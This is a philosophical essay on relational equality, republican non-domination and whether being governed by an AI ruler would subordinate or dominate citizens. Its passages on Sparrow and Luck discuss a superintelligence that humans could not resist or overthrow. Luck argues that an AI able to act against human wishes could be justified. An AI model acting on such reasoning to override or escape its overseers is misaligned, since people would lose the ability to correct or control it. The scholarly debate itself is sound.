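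Viehoff gives a domestic version of the same case. A couple want to lead a Christian life, and the wife, a church deacon, knows much more than her husband about what that involves. They would do better by their shared standards if she made the important decisions. Viehoff thinks they still have reason to decide together, unless the husband decides other matters of roughly equal importance. Giving experts extra votes allows no such exchange, because those votes count on every subject. But Viehoff concedes that equality can give way when the better decisions matter enough, and says there may be limits to the friendship one can have with a moral sage.

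A ruler drawn by lot is a harder case. Suppose officials pick one adult at random and make that person ruler for life. Landa and Pevnick point out that equal opportunity for political influence would permit this scheme, since everyone had the same chance, though nobody would think it made people social equals. In Anderson's version, which Ingham quotes, a fair lottery chooses the overseer of a plantation, and the losers work in gangs under the winner's arbitrary rule. The losers are still subordinates, even though the lottery was fair.

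Kolodny could answer that people need an opportunity to influence the decisions themselves, and that those who lose the lottery have no influence over what the ruler later decides. This excludes a ruler chosen for life by lottery, but it also casts doubt on parliaments, because voters have no formal share in the laws that parliament passes between elections. He could reply that elections are repeated, but the lottery could be repeated too. If a country of fifty million adults drew a new ruler each year, someone with sixty years of adult life would have about one chance in 830,000 of ever ruling. Almost everyone would remain a subject for life, even though everyone had an equal and recurring opportunity to rule.

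Viehoff can say more, because he asks whether people have equal control over their relationship over time. A couple who toss a coin to choose a holiday remain equals, since neither gains power over the other. If they toss a coin to decide who will make every decision from then on, one of them gains a great deal of power. Taking turns can restore equality between two people, but not among fifty million. So a relational egalitarian can accept a lottery between policies but reject one that chooses a monarch, because even if everyone had a fair chance of winning, the winner would go on to hold power, as elected politicians also do.

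### Whether elected officials stand above voters

The 535 members of the United States Congress can raise taxes, send armies abroad and change the criminal law. Landa and Pevnick think they look like the sort of ruling elite that relational egalitarians ought to oppose. Elections alone do not remove this objection, since citizens could also elect a single ruler every ten years and give him unchecked power.

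Politicians also have a lot of room to pursue their own ends. A voter has one vote to judge years of decisions, and little reason to study them, since her vote will almost certainly not decide the election. A politician could do a local company a favour that few voters would understand, and later take a well-paid job there. Organised groups, which tend to be richer, get more attention from politicians and have more influence on public opinion. Landa and Pevnick argue that no representative system could avoid these problems entirely.

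Kolodny answers that politicians may be like lawyers and accountants, to whom people delegate power without becoming their inferiors. But a client can sack her lawyer on the spot or insist on a particular course of action, whereas voters cannot bind a representative to their instructions and, in most democracies, must wait for the next election to remove her. Ingham adds that many citizens voted for somebody else and so delegated nothing. Even those who backed the winner had no choice about whether someone would have power over them. He imagines a slave whose owner's will lets him choose his next owner from a list, but who remains a slave whomever he chooses.

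Representative democracy may not be more equal than every practical alternative. Landa and Pevnick see no clear reason to think that it offers more equal opportunity than a "non-democratic meritocracy", in which officials enter government by examination and rise through performance reviews, roughly as defenders of Singapore and China describe those countries. Citizens could sit the examinations as often as they liked, so they would have a continuing formal opportunity to gain power. The well prepared would have an advantage, as the rich and well connected do in elections. Landa and Pevnick's later book, *Representative Democracy* (2025), defends elected government mainly on the instrumental grounds that it produces better-informed decisions and greater stability. Shoemaker (2024), in *Democratic Equality and the Elected Avatars of the People*, also thinks that electing representatives makes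 ordinary citizens their political inferiors. He would replace elected representatives with representative mini-publics, small bodies of citizens who stand in for the population.

Ingham defends representative democracy by denying that unequal power always makes people unequal. Suppose a workers' cooperative appoints one of its members as manager. She alone assigns the jobs, but she must follow clear criteria, and everyone knows that she will lose her place in the cooperative if she doesn't. Nobody has a reason to flatter her, because her feelings don't affect who gets which job. If the penalty were small or her colleagues seldom noticed favouritism, they would have to worry about whether she liked them, and she would be above them.

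People can also be unequal even when they have equal power. In another of Ingham's examples, a man is free to vote and officials will count his ballot like any other, but a racist gang will beat him up if he votes. His vote is as likely as anyone's to be decisive, but parties can ignore him because they expect him to stay at home whatever he thinks of them. Identification rules that require more time and money from some groups than from others can have a similar but weaker effect.

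Ingham concludes from these cases that people need equal arbitrary power. Power is arbitrary, in his sense, unless constraints on its holder lead everyone to expect that her personal wishes and interests will not affect how she uses it. Voters have arbitrary power because they may vote for anyone, for any reason, and they should all have the same amount. Politicians should have none beyond their own votes. A politician who would certainly lose her seat if she ignored the public good would be in the same position as the cooperative's manager, even if she used her own judgement about what that required.

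How well this works depends on how well elections constrain politicians, and Ingham admits that they do so imperfectly. A representative who indulges her whims may have nearly the same record at election time as one who serves her constituents. He therefore claims only that democracies plausibly constrain their leaders better than meritocracies do, because a meritocracy's leaders answer to no one. He calls this a conjecture and does not test it. Landa and Pevnick define representative democracy as a system that gives officials significant leeway to rule as they like. Ingham shows that such leeway need not put politicians above voters if politicians can use it only for public ends, but he does not show that existing democracies meet this condition.

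Ingham's reply also weakens the case for electing officials at all. He describes a judge, appointed for life, who decides according to law because a badly reasoned ruling would ruin her reputation. If everyone can rely on this, she is not above the people in her court, even though they neither chose her nor can remove her. By the same reasoning, an unelected legislature under equally strong constraints would seem not to be above the citizens. Ingham also notes that citizens could in principle have equal arbitrary power because none of them had any. Relational equality counts against giving some citizens more votes than others, and against rulers who can do as they please. But it does not by itself give anyone a claim to a vote, and whether it counts against an AI ruler depends on whether an AI can be anyone's superior.

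### Whether being below someone is bad in itself

Real hierarchies bring poverty, fear and humiliation, and these might be all that is wrong with them. The kind king treats his subjects with courtesy, and they are prosperous and safe, so if they complain that he is above them, it is fair to ask what they have lost.

Relational egalitarians mostly answer by appealing to examples. Viehoff says he assumes, without arguing for it, that readers will recognise the appeal of equality. His example of a husband who makes all the family's decisions is persuasive, because even if the husband decides well, something seems wrong if his wife could not change the arrangement when she wanted to. Kolodny argues more generally that several familiar political ideas make no sense without a claim against inferiority. This argument is only as strong as his case against rival explanations of those ideas. A sceptic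 could say that hiding a neighbour's cigarettes is wrong because it interferes with his freedom, and that people distrust even good kings because they have so often suffered under bad ones.

Marriage also differs from politics in that most citizens never meet. Viehoff suggests that an ideal of equality that began among friends and neighbours has spread to citizens generally. He also argues that unequal political power would damage private relationships. Laws regulate property, work and marriage, so if only one of two friends had a say in making them, the two would not be equals in their friendship either. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only to rulers whom their subjects might know. It would have little force against a foreign governor who never met anyone he governed, although his rule seems at least as objectionable as a native king's. Viehoff would say that the governor's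 subjects lack collective self-rule, which he treats as a separate value.

Some hierarchies are clearly acceptable, such as those between parents and young children. In a later paper that Ingham discusses, Viehoff suggests that unequal power creates an objectionable hierarchy only if people cannot reasonably see how it could be justified consistently with everyone's equal moral importance. This would explain why elected politicians' greater power is acceptable. But Ingham points out that supporters of expert rule also offer a justification that treats everyone's interests as equally important. If such a justification removes the objection, relational equality gives no reason to prefer democracy to expert rule.

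If we keep the objection, we have to accept that a well-justified inequality can still put some people below others, and that this is bad even when the inequality is justified overall. Viehoff takes this position in his earlier paper. He thinks that when a couple give up equal control because the decisions matter too much, they regret it because they are committed to equality. Although a sceptic can attribute the regret to habit, the deacon's husband might well feel it even if he never doubted that his wife would decide better and never feared that she would use her position against him.

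## Non-domination: freedom from power one does not control

Republicans say that the kind king's subjects have lost their freedom, because they can live as they like only as long as the king lets them. "Republican" here refers to a tradition of thought that began in ancient Rome. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who has done much to revive it, defines freedom as the absence of domination, meaning that a person is free if she controls any power that others have to interfere in her choices. He therefore argues that people can be free under a state only if they share control of it.

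### The kindly master

The standard example is a slave whose master never interferes with him. The slave works, marries and travels as he chooses, without orders or punishment. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) explains that Roman republicans still counted such a slave as unfree, because his master could stop him at any moment. If he goes to the next town, he goes with his master's permission, even if neither of them mentions it.

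For the liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin, freedom was the absence of interference, which implies that a slave is free as long as nobody interferes with him. People interfere with a choice when they remove an option, attach a penalty to it or deceive the chooser about it. Berlin compared options to doors and held that every door must be open, including those a person has no wish to use. Thomas Hobbes had required only that the door she wants to use be open, but Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper, because someone who can shut any door whenever he likes has the final say, even if every door is open today.

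Pettit's argument against Berlin follows the pattern of Berlin's argument against Hobbes. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave could free himself by charming his master into leaving him alone. But Pettit argues that nobody becomes free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet" (quoted in Simpson 2017, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*).

Someone can also interfere without dominating. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, and she promises to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses him a drink tonight, she interferes with him, but on his terms. If she kept the key because she had decided he was better off sober, she would dominate him, however good her motives. For Pettit, something outside a powerful person has to hold her back, because even someone who sincerely believes that interference is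 wrong may change her mind or act against her principles.

Some liberals think they can explain the slave's complaint without a new idea of freedom. They argue that even a kind master may turn cruel or die in debt, so the slave runs a high risk of interference over his lifetime. Pettit agrees that this risk matters, but thinks that being in someone's power is a further ground for complaint, whatever the risk. Simpson doubts that argument can settle this. He points out that "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like a complaint, while "She could interfere, but she will not" sounds like a reassurance. The two sides would disagree sharply about a ruler with decades of good conduct, because that record lowers the risk of interference but leaves the ruler's power unchanged.

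### The eyeball test

Nobody can have complete protection in every choice, so Pettit concentrates on the basic liberties, such as speech, religion, association, movement, ownership and changing jobs. The law has to define them so that everyone can exercise them at the same time and still benefit. For example, drivers cannot each choose which side of the road to use, and a right to address a meeting whenever one likes is of little use if everyone else is talking too.

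Pettit proposes the eyeball test for deciding how much protection is enough. People have enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of the other's power to interfere.

Suppose a shop worker opposes the government at election time, and her employer can legally dismiss anyone for any reason. He has never objected to her opinions, but she has good reason to watch what she says, so she fails the test. She would probably pass if the law banned dismissal for political opinions, gave her an affordable way to enforce the ban, and provided enough support for her to survive without the job. Her employer could still be far richer than she is. Whether she passes depends on how well she is protected, not on whether she is timid or defiant.

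### From freedom to control of the state

Such protection requires a state, and the state is far more powerful than any employer. Pettit's argument for democracy can be set out in six steps.

1. People are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their basic liberties.
2. Without laws, stronger people would have such a power over weaker ones, even if they were too kind to use it.
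3. Only a state can make and enforce the necessary laws, and it has to interfere with people to do so, by taxing and punishing them.
4. The state therefore dominates its citizens unless they control how it interferes.
5. No citizen can claim more than an equal share of this control without dominating the others.
6. So citizens are free only if they share equally in controlling the state.

Pettit's book *On the People's Terms* (2012) requires this control to be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious. Control is individualised if each citizen has an equal share in it. It is unconditioned if it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. Votes alone cannot ensure this. As Simpson explains, if a government could safely ignore an election, citizens would have influence only with its permission. Citizens must therefore be ready to resist through protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme,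 revolution, and the government must be anxious not to provoke them. Control is efficacious if it shapes the state's decisions enough that citizens who lose can regard the result as bad luck.

Pettit calls this last standard the tough-luck test. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) gives the example of a decision to build a prison near people who don't want it. The system passes if the planning authority must publish its criteria, apply them to every town, hear objections and answer to the courts and an elected council. The residents then have reason to think that the site would have been chosen even if no official had anything against them. The system fails if ministers can put prisons wherever they please and the residents belong to a minority whose votes no party needs. Even if the site is the best one available, that procedure gives them no reason to believe that ill will or indifference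 played no decisive part. Because the test applies to the system, a minister may despise the town and the system still passes if its proper working would have led to the same choice.

The tough-luck test is more demanding than Kolodny's measure of equal influence, which, as Pettit notes, even a country with widespread gerrymandering could satisfy. Under the tough-luck test, a group that repeatedly loses because no party needs its support has good reason to complain.

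Elections are only part of the remedy. A state could dominate people by forbidding them to leave, by singling some of them out, or by imposing whatever general laws it liked. A constitutional right to leave would deal with the first danger, and independent courts with the second. To deal with the third, citizens need to be able to choose lawmakers and challenge them in the courts, in the media and on the streets. Pettit thinks judges, statisticians and those who set interest rates are better appointed than elected, because elections would tempt them to please their supporters. He admits that elections may be only a moderately good way to choose lawmakers, and sometimes a very bad one. He values elections because they remind people of their power and give those who take part in good faith a reason to defend free speech and association.

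The weakest step is the move from each citizen's freedom to everyone's shared control. A lorry driver who loses the vote on the fuel tax doesn't control the tax, and her equal share in a decision made by millions is tiny. Simpson compares her to a gang member whose own gang attacks him. He had as much influence as anyone else over what the gang did, but he didn't control the attack. Pettit accepts that no citizen can turn the state's commands into her own. He claims only that citizens together can constrain the state in a way that protects each of them. That is weaker control than the man has over the friend who keeps his key.

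Republicans also disagree about who must control power. Lovett and Pettit (2019) report in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that some think the person exposed to the power must control it, directly or indirectly, while others think allies or well-designed legal constraints can do so for her. On the second view, a ruler whom citizens did not choose and could not remove might not dominate them if a constitution constrained him tightly enough. To establish that freedom requires democracy, Pettit has to show that no constitution would constrain a ruler for long unless the people could enforce it.

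### Whether the people dominate each citizen

Simpson argues that the people's power to resist the state defeats the theory, because a people strong enough to control the state is also strong enough to crush any one of its members. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can together interfere with him, but none of whom can do so alone. In the first version, one master wants to interfere and the other two are benevolent and refuse. The slave is at the mercy of those two, since either could change her mind. In the second version, all three are benevolent. Two masters would now have to turn against the slave instead of one, but he still has reason to keep them happy, and only their goodwill restrains them. Pettit does not accept goodwill as a basis for freedom, so he should say that the slave is unfree in both versions.

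Simpson gives a more realistic example from rural India. A Dalit, a member of a group that the caste system treats as untouchable, draws water from a well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, people have lynched Dalits for this. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely rejected caste, and he now uses the well without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions prevent them from attacking him, so by Pettit's standard they still dominate him. Everyone who lives in society is exposed to people who could combine against them, so by that standard nobody would be free, including kings and generals.

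Simpson argues that Pettit cannot reply that a crowd has no power until it organises, because no citizen can carry out a revolution alone, and the people must have the power to resist before they begin to use it. Bathers on a beach likewise have the power to form a chain and rescue a swimmer before they link arms. Either unorganised groups have such powers, in which case the villagers dominate the Dalit, or they do not, in which case the people cannot control the state and it dominates everybody.

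Lovett and Pettit reply that some unorganised groups have these powers and others lack them. A group can do something only if its members would know that they all wanted to do it and had an obvious plan for doing it. Suppose a woman jogs through a park each evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Even if two of them secretly want to, they have no power over her while neither knows about the other, and asking is risky in a healthy society. By contrast, when a black customer enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the rest will support that person. They dominate him even if they leave him alone.

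In a healthy democracy, citizens can count on one another's support in resisting a government that cancels an election, but not in persecuting a neighbour. Pettit compares them to drivers, who together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road. Drivers have no collective power to attack cyclists, because the rules give them no plan for doing so.

This reply answers the charge that every crowd dominates everyone, but it weakens the argument against Berlin that started from flattery. The three benevolent masters could agree on a plan in a minute's conversation. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave might well have reason to fear them, but say he would fear a power they may soon acquire, not one they already have. They say the eyeball test covers only fear of power that others already have. So a person can have good reason to flatter those around him and still be free of their domination.

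Elections also give a majority that wants to persecute a minority a way to coordinate, because its members can vote for a party that promises to do it. Pettit would rely on entrenched rights, independent courts and special majorities to stop such a party. But he accepts that a people might also change its constitution by unconstitutional means, which he describes as a power it could acquire but does not yet have. Whether or not that description is right, a minority's safety depends in part on most citizens continuing to support the protections.

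Simpson concludes that freedom always rests partly on civic virtue, people's willingness to restrain themselves, and he defends this position again in a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust* (2019). If he is right, republicans defending democracy need to explain why relying on a ruler's self-restraint is incompatible with freedom when relying on a neighbour's is not. They could say that neighbours depend on one another's restraint equally, while subjects depend on a ruler who does not depend on them. That is a good answer, but it appeals to equality more than to freedom.

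### Unfree or inferior

Kolodny thinks the real complaint about domination is inequality. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls worries about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other worries: that people will invade one's body or property, and that one has a low place in a social hierarchy. A kindly master will not invade his slave's body or property, so the wrong must be that he stands above the slave. Kolodny also agrees with Simpson that domination would be inescapable if exposure to other people's power were enough for it. But inferiority is escapable, because a crowd of equals does not rank above anyone.

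Pettit answers that Kolodny confuses two kinds of possibility. A master who can interfere has a power now, and the slave can complain about that power however unlikely the master is to use it. Strangers who might one day combine pose only a risk, which matters in proportion to its probability. Pettit grants that slavery and caste can motivate both theories. He cites Jake Zuehl's remark that their wrongness is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that they are wrong for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Such examples cannot show which theory is correct, and it is more useful to look for cases in which domination occurs without subordination, or the reverse.

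| | Domination, according to Pettit | Subordination, according to Kolodny as Pettit reads him |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of power | Power to interfere in someone's choices | Power over someone, more power than she has over third parties, or higher unmerited regard |
| Who can hold it | Any agent, including a company or a state | Only another human being |
| Who must be aware of it | The holder; the victim need not know | Normally both |
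| When it is clearly objectionable | When it threatens basic liberties | When nothing tempers it, such as being brief, limited in scope or easy to escape |
| Whether law is needed between citizens | Yes, and it can be enough | It helps, but is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient |

Kolodny describes a case of subordination without domination. Suppose the law sets harsher penalties for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, but both penalties deter equally well. Black people are as safe as white people and nobody dominates them, yet the law marks them as worth less. Pettit's theory doesn't obviously explain what is wrong with this law, which seems to be a gap in the theory.

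Domination without subordination is also possible. A woman may discover that, years earlier, someone could have controlled her basic choices. On Pettit's view she was less free than she thought, though she had never felt or acted like an inferior. A state can also dominate its citizens, but Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to say that a person ranks below a corporate body. On his view, a citizen's complaint of subordination must be against the officials, since the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

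Pettit uses the example of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which the law gives Torvald power over his wife Nora. He says that if subordination were the problem, Torvald could solve it without a change in the law by being entirely goodwilled and regretting his power, and Nora could solve it by refusing to submit. This doesn't quite follow from Kolodny's account as Pettit presents it, in which a superior's use of his power, his approval of it, and an inferior's submission to it are each enough for subordination. Nora is still subordinate if she is grateful to Torvald for his restraint, however much he regrets his power, or if she defies him and he uses it. They would both have to change to end her subordination, and even then the law would let him overrule her the next day. Pettit's theory therefore better explains why she would want the law changed.

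The dispute also affects how strongly each theory supports democracy. Kolodny thinks officials need not be anyone's superiors if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under the laws they make, answer to citizens and give citizens equal influence. His 2023 book leaves open whether equal influence is needed when the other conditions hold. Pettit adds that officials could apparently meet such conditions of their own accord, whereas he wants citizens to be able to impose them. On Kolodny's theory, a conscientious government that nobody elected might therefore subordinate no one, but on Pettit's it would dominate everyone if citizens could not control it.

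### Whether democracy is a means to freedom

Pettit's argument for democracy does not depend on how good the decisions are, so it counts as intrinsic when we compare democracy with a wiser ruler. A ruler who makes excellent decisions is still a master if the people do not control the ruler's power. But Pettit values democracy for the sake of freedom, so democracy could be only a means to freedom, and something else might replace it.

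Pettit says that laws make people free just by being there, whether or not anyone notices them, as antibodies make a person immune just by being in her blood. He denies that this relation is one of cause and effect. If equal control of the state is related to freedom in the same way, it is part of being free under a state, and a ruler who took it away could not restore that freedom by governing well.

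Lovett and Pettit say that institutions should make non-domination as probable as possible, and that republicans usually value it because it is good for people's well-being. Kantian republicans such as Rainer Forst instead defend it on grounds of duty. If the aim is to minimize domination, private domination counts too, and bad policy can cause a great deal of it. Pettit points out that people who are homeless, hungry or urgently ill may have to accept help on whatever terms others offer. An unelected government that ended destitution would free many people from domination by employers, landlords and relatives, but it would place everyone under its own power. Pettit wants protection against both state and private power, which leaves open what a people should do if it can have only one.

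Even if popular control is part of freedom, other considerations might outweigh it. Pettit accepts that there are other values but thinks non-domination alone is enough to guide a just state. On that view, greater wealth would be a reason to give up control of the state only to the extent that it made people less dependent on one another.

Elections are easier to replace than popular control. Simpson points out that Pettit's theory does not strictly require elections. It could be satisfied by another accurate way to learn what citizens want, a procedure that gives their wishes equal influence on policy, and a people ready to resist a government that ignores the results. Simpson suggests that analysis of search queries and social media posts might one day show what citizens want. Pettit could object that elections also keep people aware of their power, but other institutions might have the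 same effect. Whatever replaced voting, citizens would still need to be able to challenge the government and, in the end, to resist it. Otherwise they would have influence only with its permission.

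## Whether being governed by an AI is subordination or domination

Relational egalitarians and republicans both use examples of humans ruling other humans. A king stands above his subjects, and a master can interfere with his slave at any moment. If an AI made the laws, no citizen would stand above another, but it is unclear whether the AI would be their master.

Lechterman presents this as a problem for philosophers who value democracy as part of a society of equals. They object to monarchy and oligarchy because giving some people more power suggests that those people are wiser than others or matter more. Nobody would doubt that his algocrat was wiser than its subjects. But it is not a human person, has no continuing social relations with citizens, and does not live among them expecting privileges for holding office. He thinks the case for democracy would be hard to sustain if the algocrat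 governed dramatically better without creating social inequalities.

### Equal powerlessness

Citizens under AI rule would have equal political power, because none would have any. This seems to satisfy relational egalitarians, since no citizen would have more say than another. Viehoff accepts that a coin toss or an outside arbitrator could have authority over equals.

Kolodny's theory may also permit rule by AI. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) explain that he distinguishes "merely equal" procedures, such as lotteries, from "positive" ones, such as votes, in which people have some input. A lottery might be the right way to draft soldiers and a vote the right way to choose an executive. But Sparks and Jayaram argue that egalitarians have a general reason to prefer procedures that take no input, because any procedure that takes input can be captured by a faction. Kolodny also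 writes favourably of inherited laws. Dead legislators still shape people's lives, but they are nobody's superiors because nobody has continuing social relations with them. An AI ruler might be nobody's superior for the same reason.

But equal powerlessness makes citizens equal only to one another. Prison inmates all have the same power over the rules, which is none, but they are still below the governor. Suppose the prison has no governor or guards, only doors that open and close on a timer nobody can reset. The inmates are just as confined, but it is hard to name anyone they are below. Whether AI rule is subordination depends on whether the AI is more like the governor or the timer.

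Republicans hold that people can be equal to one another and still be unfree, as two slaves of the same master are. Citizens who are equally powerless under an AI can therefore still be dominated, unless an AI is not the kind of thing that can dominate.

### A friendly superintelligence as master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, hope to make it friendly, so that it cares about human interests. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not help. His argument relies on Pettit's theory of freedom and has six steps.

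1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them, that is, only if nothing has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
3. A superintelligence would have the power to interfere in human choices, and could defeat any attempt to restrain it.
4. Its friendliness would affect how it used this power, but would not give people control over it.
5. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people.
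6. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The fourth step is the most controversial. Pettit once described interference as arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they judge those interests. One might object that a friendly AI would track those interests very closely. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used for people's good is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

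Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for asking people what they want, listening to their debates and carrying out their decisions. But he thinks power must be "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. If a government fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to stop it and, in the end, overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

Sparrow argues that if engineers instead guaranteed that the AI would never want to harm anyone, it would still be people's master, because they would be free only if it could not act against them. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence. He also suspects that a system unable to form certain desires would not be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. He adds that fixing its motives permanently would be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might come to differ from people's own.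 He concludes that, if there is a real risk of creating superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

This argument depends on how capable an AI is, not on what office it holds. An AI adviser that could outwit everyone would dominate citizens even if parliament made every decision. The AI in the test case might be much weaker. It could be an excellent judge of policy with no means of defending itself, whose decisions bind people only because the law makes them binding and the police enforce them. If that AI dominates citizens, it is because the constitution gives them no way to recall it.

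In a reply to Sparrow, *Freedom, AI and God* (*AI & Society*, 2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck points out that the same argument applies to God, understood as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God's goodness gives people no control over God's power, and they could not overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God does not exist, which many people, including some atheists, would find hard to accept. Luck also answers the doubt about agency by noting that most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents.

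Luck concedes that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but denies that they should always want to be free of domination. He imagines a future in which technology has made humanity so decadent that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. Humanity will destroy or subjugate all other sentient life unless the AI can act against human wishes and stop the attack. The future in which the AI stops it is better, although people are less free. Luck concludes that people should want optimal freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them when that is right. He compares this to Anca Gheaus's view that parents may have some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of adequate care and intimacy.

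Luck's example shows that domination can be worth accepting, but it supports giving an AI much less power than it would need to govern. An AI could have the power to prevent an atrocity without setting the health budget. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, because the benefit would not be worth the loss of freedom. He also admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

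### Automating the work of officials

Sparrow and Luck both discuss an AI with a will, which could choose whether to turn against people. Sparks and Jayaram have simpler systems in mind and reach almost the opposite conclusion. They define "rule by automation" as the use of any automated process in place of human discretion when applying, enforcing or adjudicating the law, such as a camera that issues tickets to drivers who run red lights. They argue that republicans and relational egalitarians should welcome such systems for the same reasons they welcome the rule of law.

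Somebody has to decide what the law requires in each case. Suppose the police may search anyone of whom they have "reasonable suspicion". Pettit would accept this discretion if people could contest searches and have abuses punished, had good grounds to trust the police, shared equally in making the law, and could all accept the reasons behind it. Sparks and Jayaram think that a man stopped by an officer is still partly at her mercy, because the standard is vague and the courts will often defer to her judgement. The worry about domination was always about being subject to someone's will, even a good one. Pettit could once have answered that effective government needs this discretion, but that answer is weaker if a machine can apply the law instead.

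Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system cannot dominate anyone, because it has no will. They add that it follows its rules consistently, so people can predict what will happen to them and plan accordingly, and that nobody has any reason to flatter it, because its decisions don't depend on mood.

One objection is that such a system merely carries out the will of whoever built it. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers are subject to the bankers, not to a neutral rule. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even this is an improvement in one respect, since the bankers set their criteria in advance and cannot favour or punish a particular applicant. But they accept that avoiding domination also requires that the people's representatives, or officials they delegate to, introduce the system, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it gives weight only to considerations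 everyone can accept.

Because of these conditions, the argument supports giving an AI the tax inspector's job but not parliament's. Replacing the inspector is harmless only because citizens have equal influence over the people who make the tax law. Sparks and Jayaram rely on that continuing influence to show that an automated system is not simply enforcing somebody else's will. Citizens would not have it under AI rule, so the claim a defender of AI rule might make, that a machine without a will can also replace a legislator, does not follow from the inspector's case.

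They also admit that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sentenced them to prison, even justly. One possible reason is that a judge could be put on trial herself and a machine could not, but judges seldom are. They prefer the explanation that a defendant can blame or resent a judge, and she can feel it. He can criticise a machine's decision, but it makes no sense to resent the machine. They suggest that being open to one another's blame may be necessary for living as equals, and compare it to marriage, in which something is missing if the partners never hold anything against each other. This may well explain the unease, but objecting that nobody is there to answer to you is different from objecting that somebody is above you.

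### What can be a master or a superior

Whether an AI can subordinate or dominate anyone depends on what a superior or a master has to be. Philosophers have given at least three answers: a member of society, a person, or an agent.

Lechterman's challenge partly relies on the first. The algocrat is outside society, so it has no social rank. The first would explain why dead legislators are nobody's superiors, but it would also excuse a foreign governor who never meets his subjects, so it seems too narrow.

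Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, gives the second answer. He describes the claim against inferiority as a claim against being inferior to "another natural individual", which covers the foreign governor but apparently excludes AI systems. A theory of equality might include this limit because people who matter equally can reasonably object if one of them ranks above the rest. A traffic camera does not matter in that way, so nobody's standing suffers by comparison with it.

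Pettit holds that any agent can be a master, but a storm or market pressure cannot. An agent can change its mind, so the people in its power have to wonder what it will decide and whether they have offended it.

Some republicans deny that domination needs an agent. Sparks and Jayaram discuss Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as well as women, but only the men can count on the authorities to punish him. In her view, only the women suffer domination, and they suffer it from a system that gives them a lower standing than men. Similarly, Vincent Chiao thinks the basic wrong of slavery is that the law marks the slave as his master's inferior, whatever the master might do. These views make AI rule harder to condemn. An AI would not have to be an agent in order to dominate, but if domination is unequal standing under the law, an AI that gave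 every citizen the same standing would not dominate anyone.

It also matters how much agency an AI needs to count as exercising power. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. He studies the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as search engines, social networks and chatbots. Saying that such a system has power over its users usually means that the people who designed or deployed it do. These systems also give some users power over others, for example by helping a crowd find and harass someone, and over time they change social institutions such as markets and the press.

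Lazar thinks such systems combine two kinds of power that used to be separate. A law or a language shapes millions of lives, but it changes slowly and nobody can adjust it to each person. A matchmaker or broker can adapt to each client but serves only a few. An algorithm can shape millions of lives and adapt to each person, and one executive can change it for billions of people, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he decided to reduce the spread of polarising political content on Facebook.

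Lazar argues that an AI system sometimes exercises power itself, when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and deployers could not foresee and control. His example is Claude, a language model that the AI company Anthropic trained with a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. The first version had many overlaps and conflicts and did not rank its principles, so the model did most of the interpreting. Lazar concludes that when Claude refuses a request, the company and the model both exercise power over the user. This does not imply that the model is morally responsible.

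By this standard the AI in the test case would exercise power, because if its designers could foresee all its policies, they would have little need for it. But a system can exercise power in Lazar's sense without being an agent in any richer sense, let alone a person. He treats all power over people as suspect until someone justifies it, because it threatens liberty, relational equality and collective self-determination. Supporters of AI rule therefore have to justify it, but this doesn't show that the AI itself would be anyone's superior.

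### Four kinds of AI ruler

Whether citizens would be subordinated or dominated depends on the kind of AI ruler and on what can count as a superior or master. The table shows who or what would stand above citizens in each case.

| The AI | A member of society | A person | An agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a fixed rule | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Serves its owners | The owners, if they belong to the society | The owners | The owners, and the AI if it decides some things itself |
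| Has aims of its own | Nobody | Nobody | The AI |
| Has moral status | The AI, if it lives among citizens as one of them | The AI, if moral status is enough to make it a person | The AI, if it also has aims |

Suppose a past parliament adopted a formula for the fuel tax, had a computer apply it, and made it impossible to change. No one would stand above a lorry driver because of this tax, and no one would dominate her. She could complain that the formula is out of date and that nobody can correct it, as she might complain about a constitution that nobody can amend. But a fixed rule can still put some citizens above others, even when all of them are equally powerless to change it. If the formula exempted the descendants of the old nobility, for example, they would rank above her.

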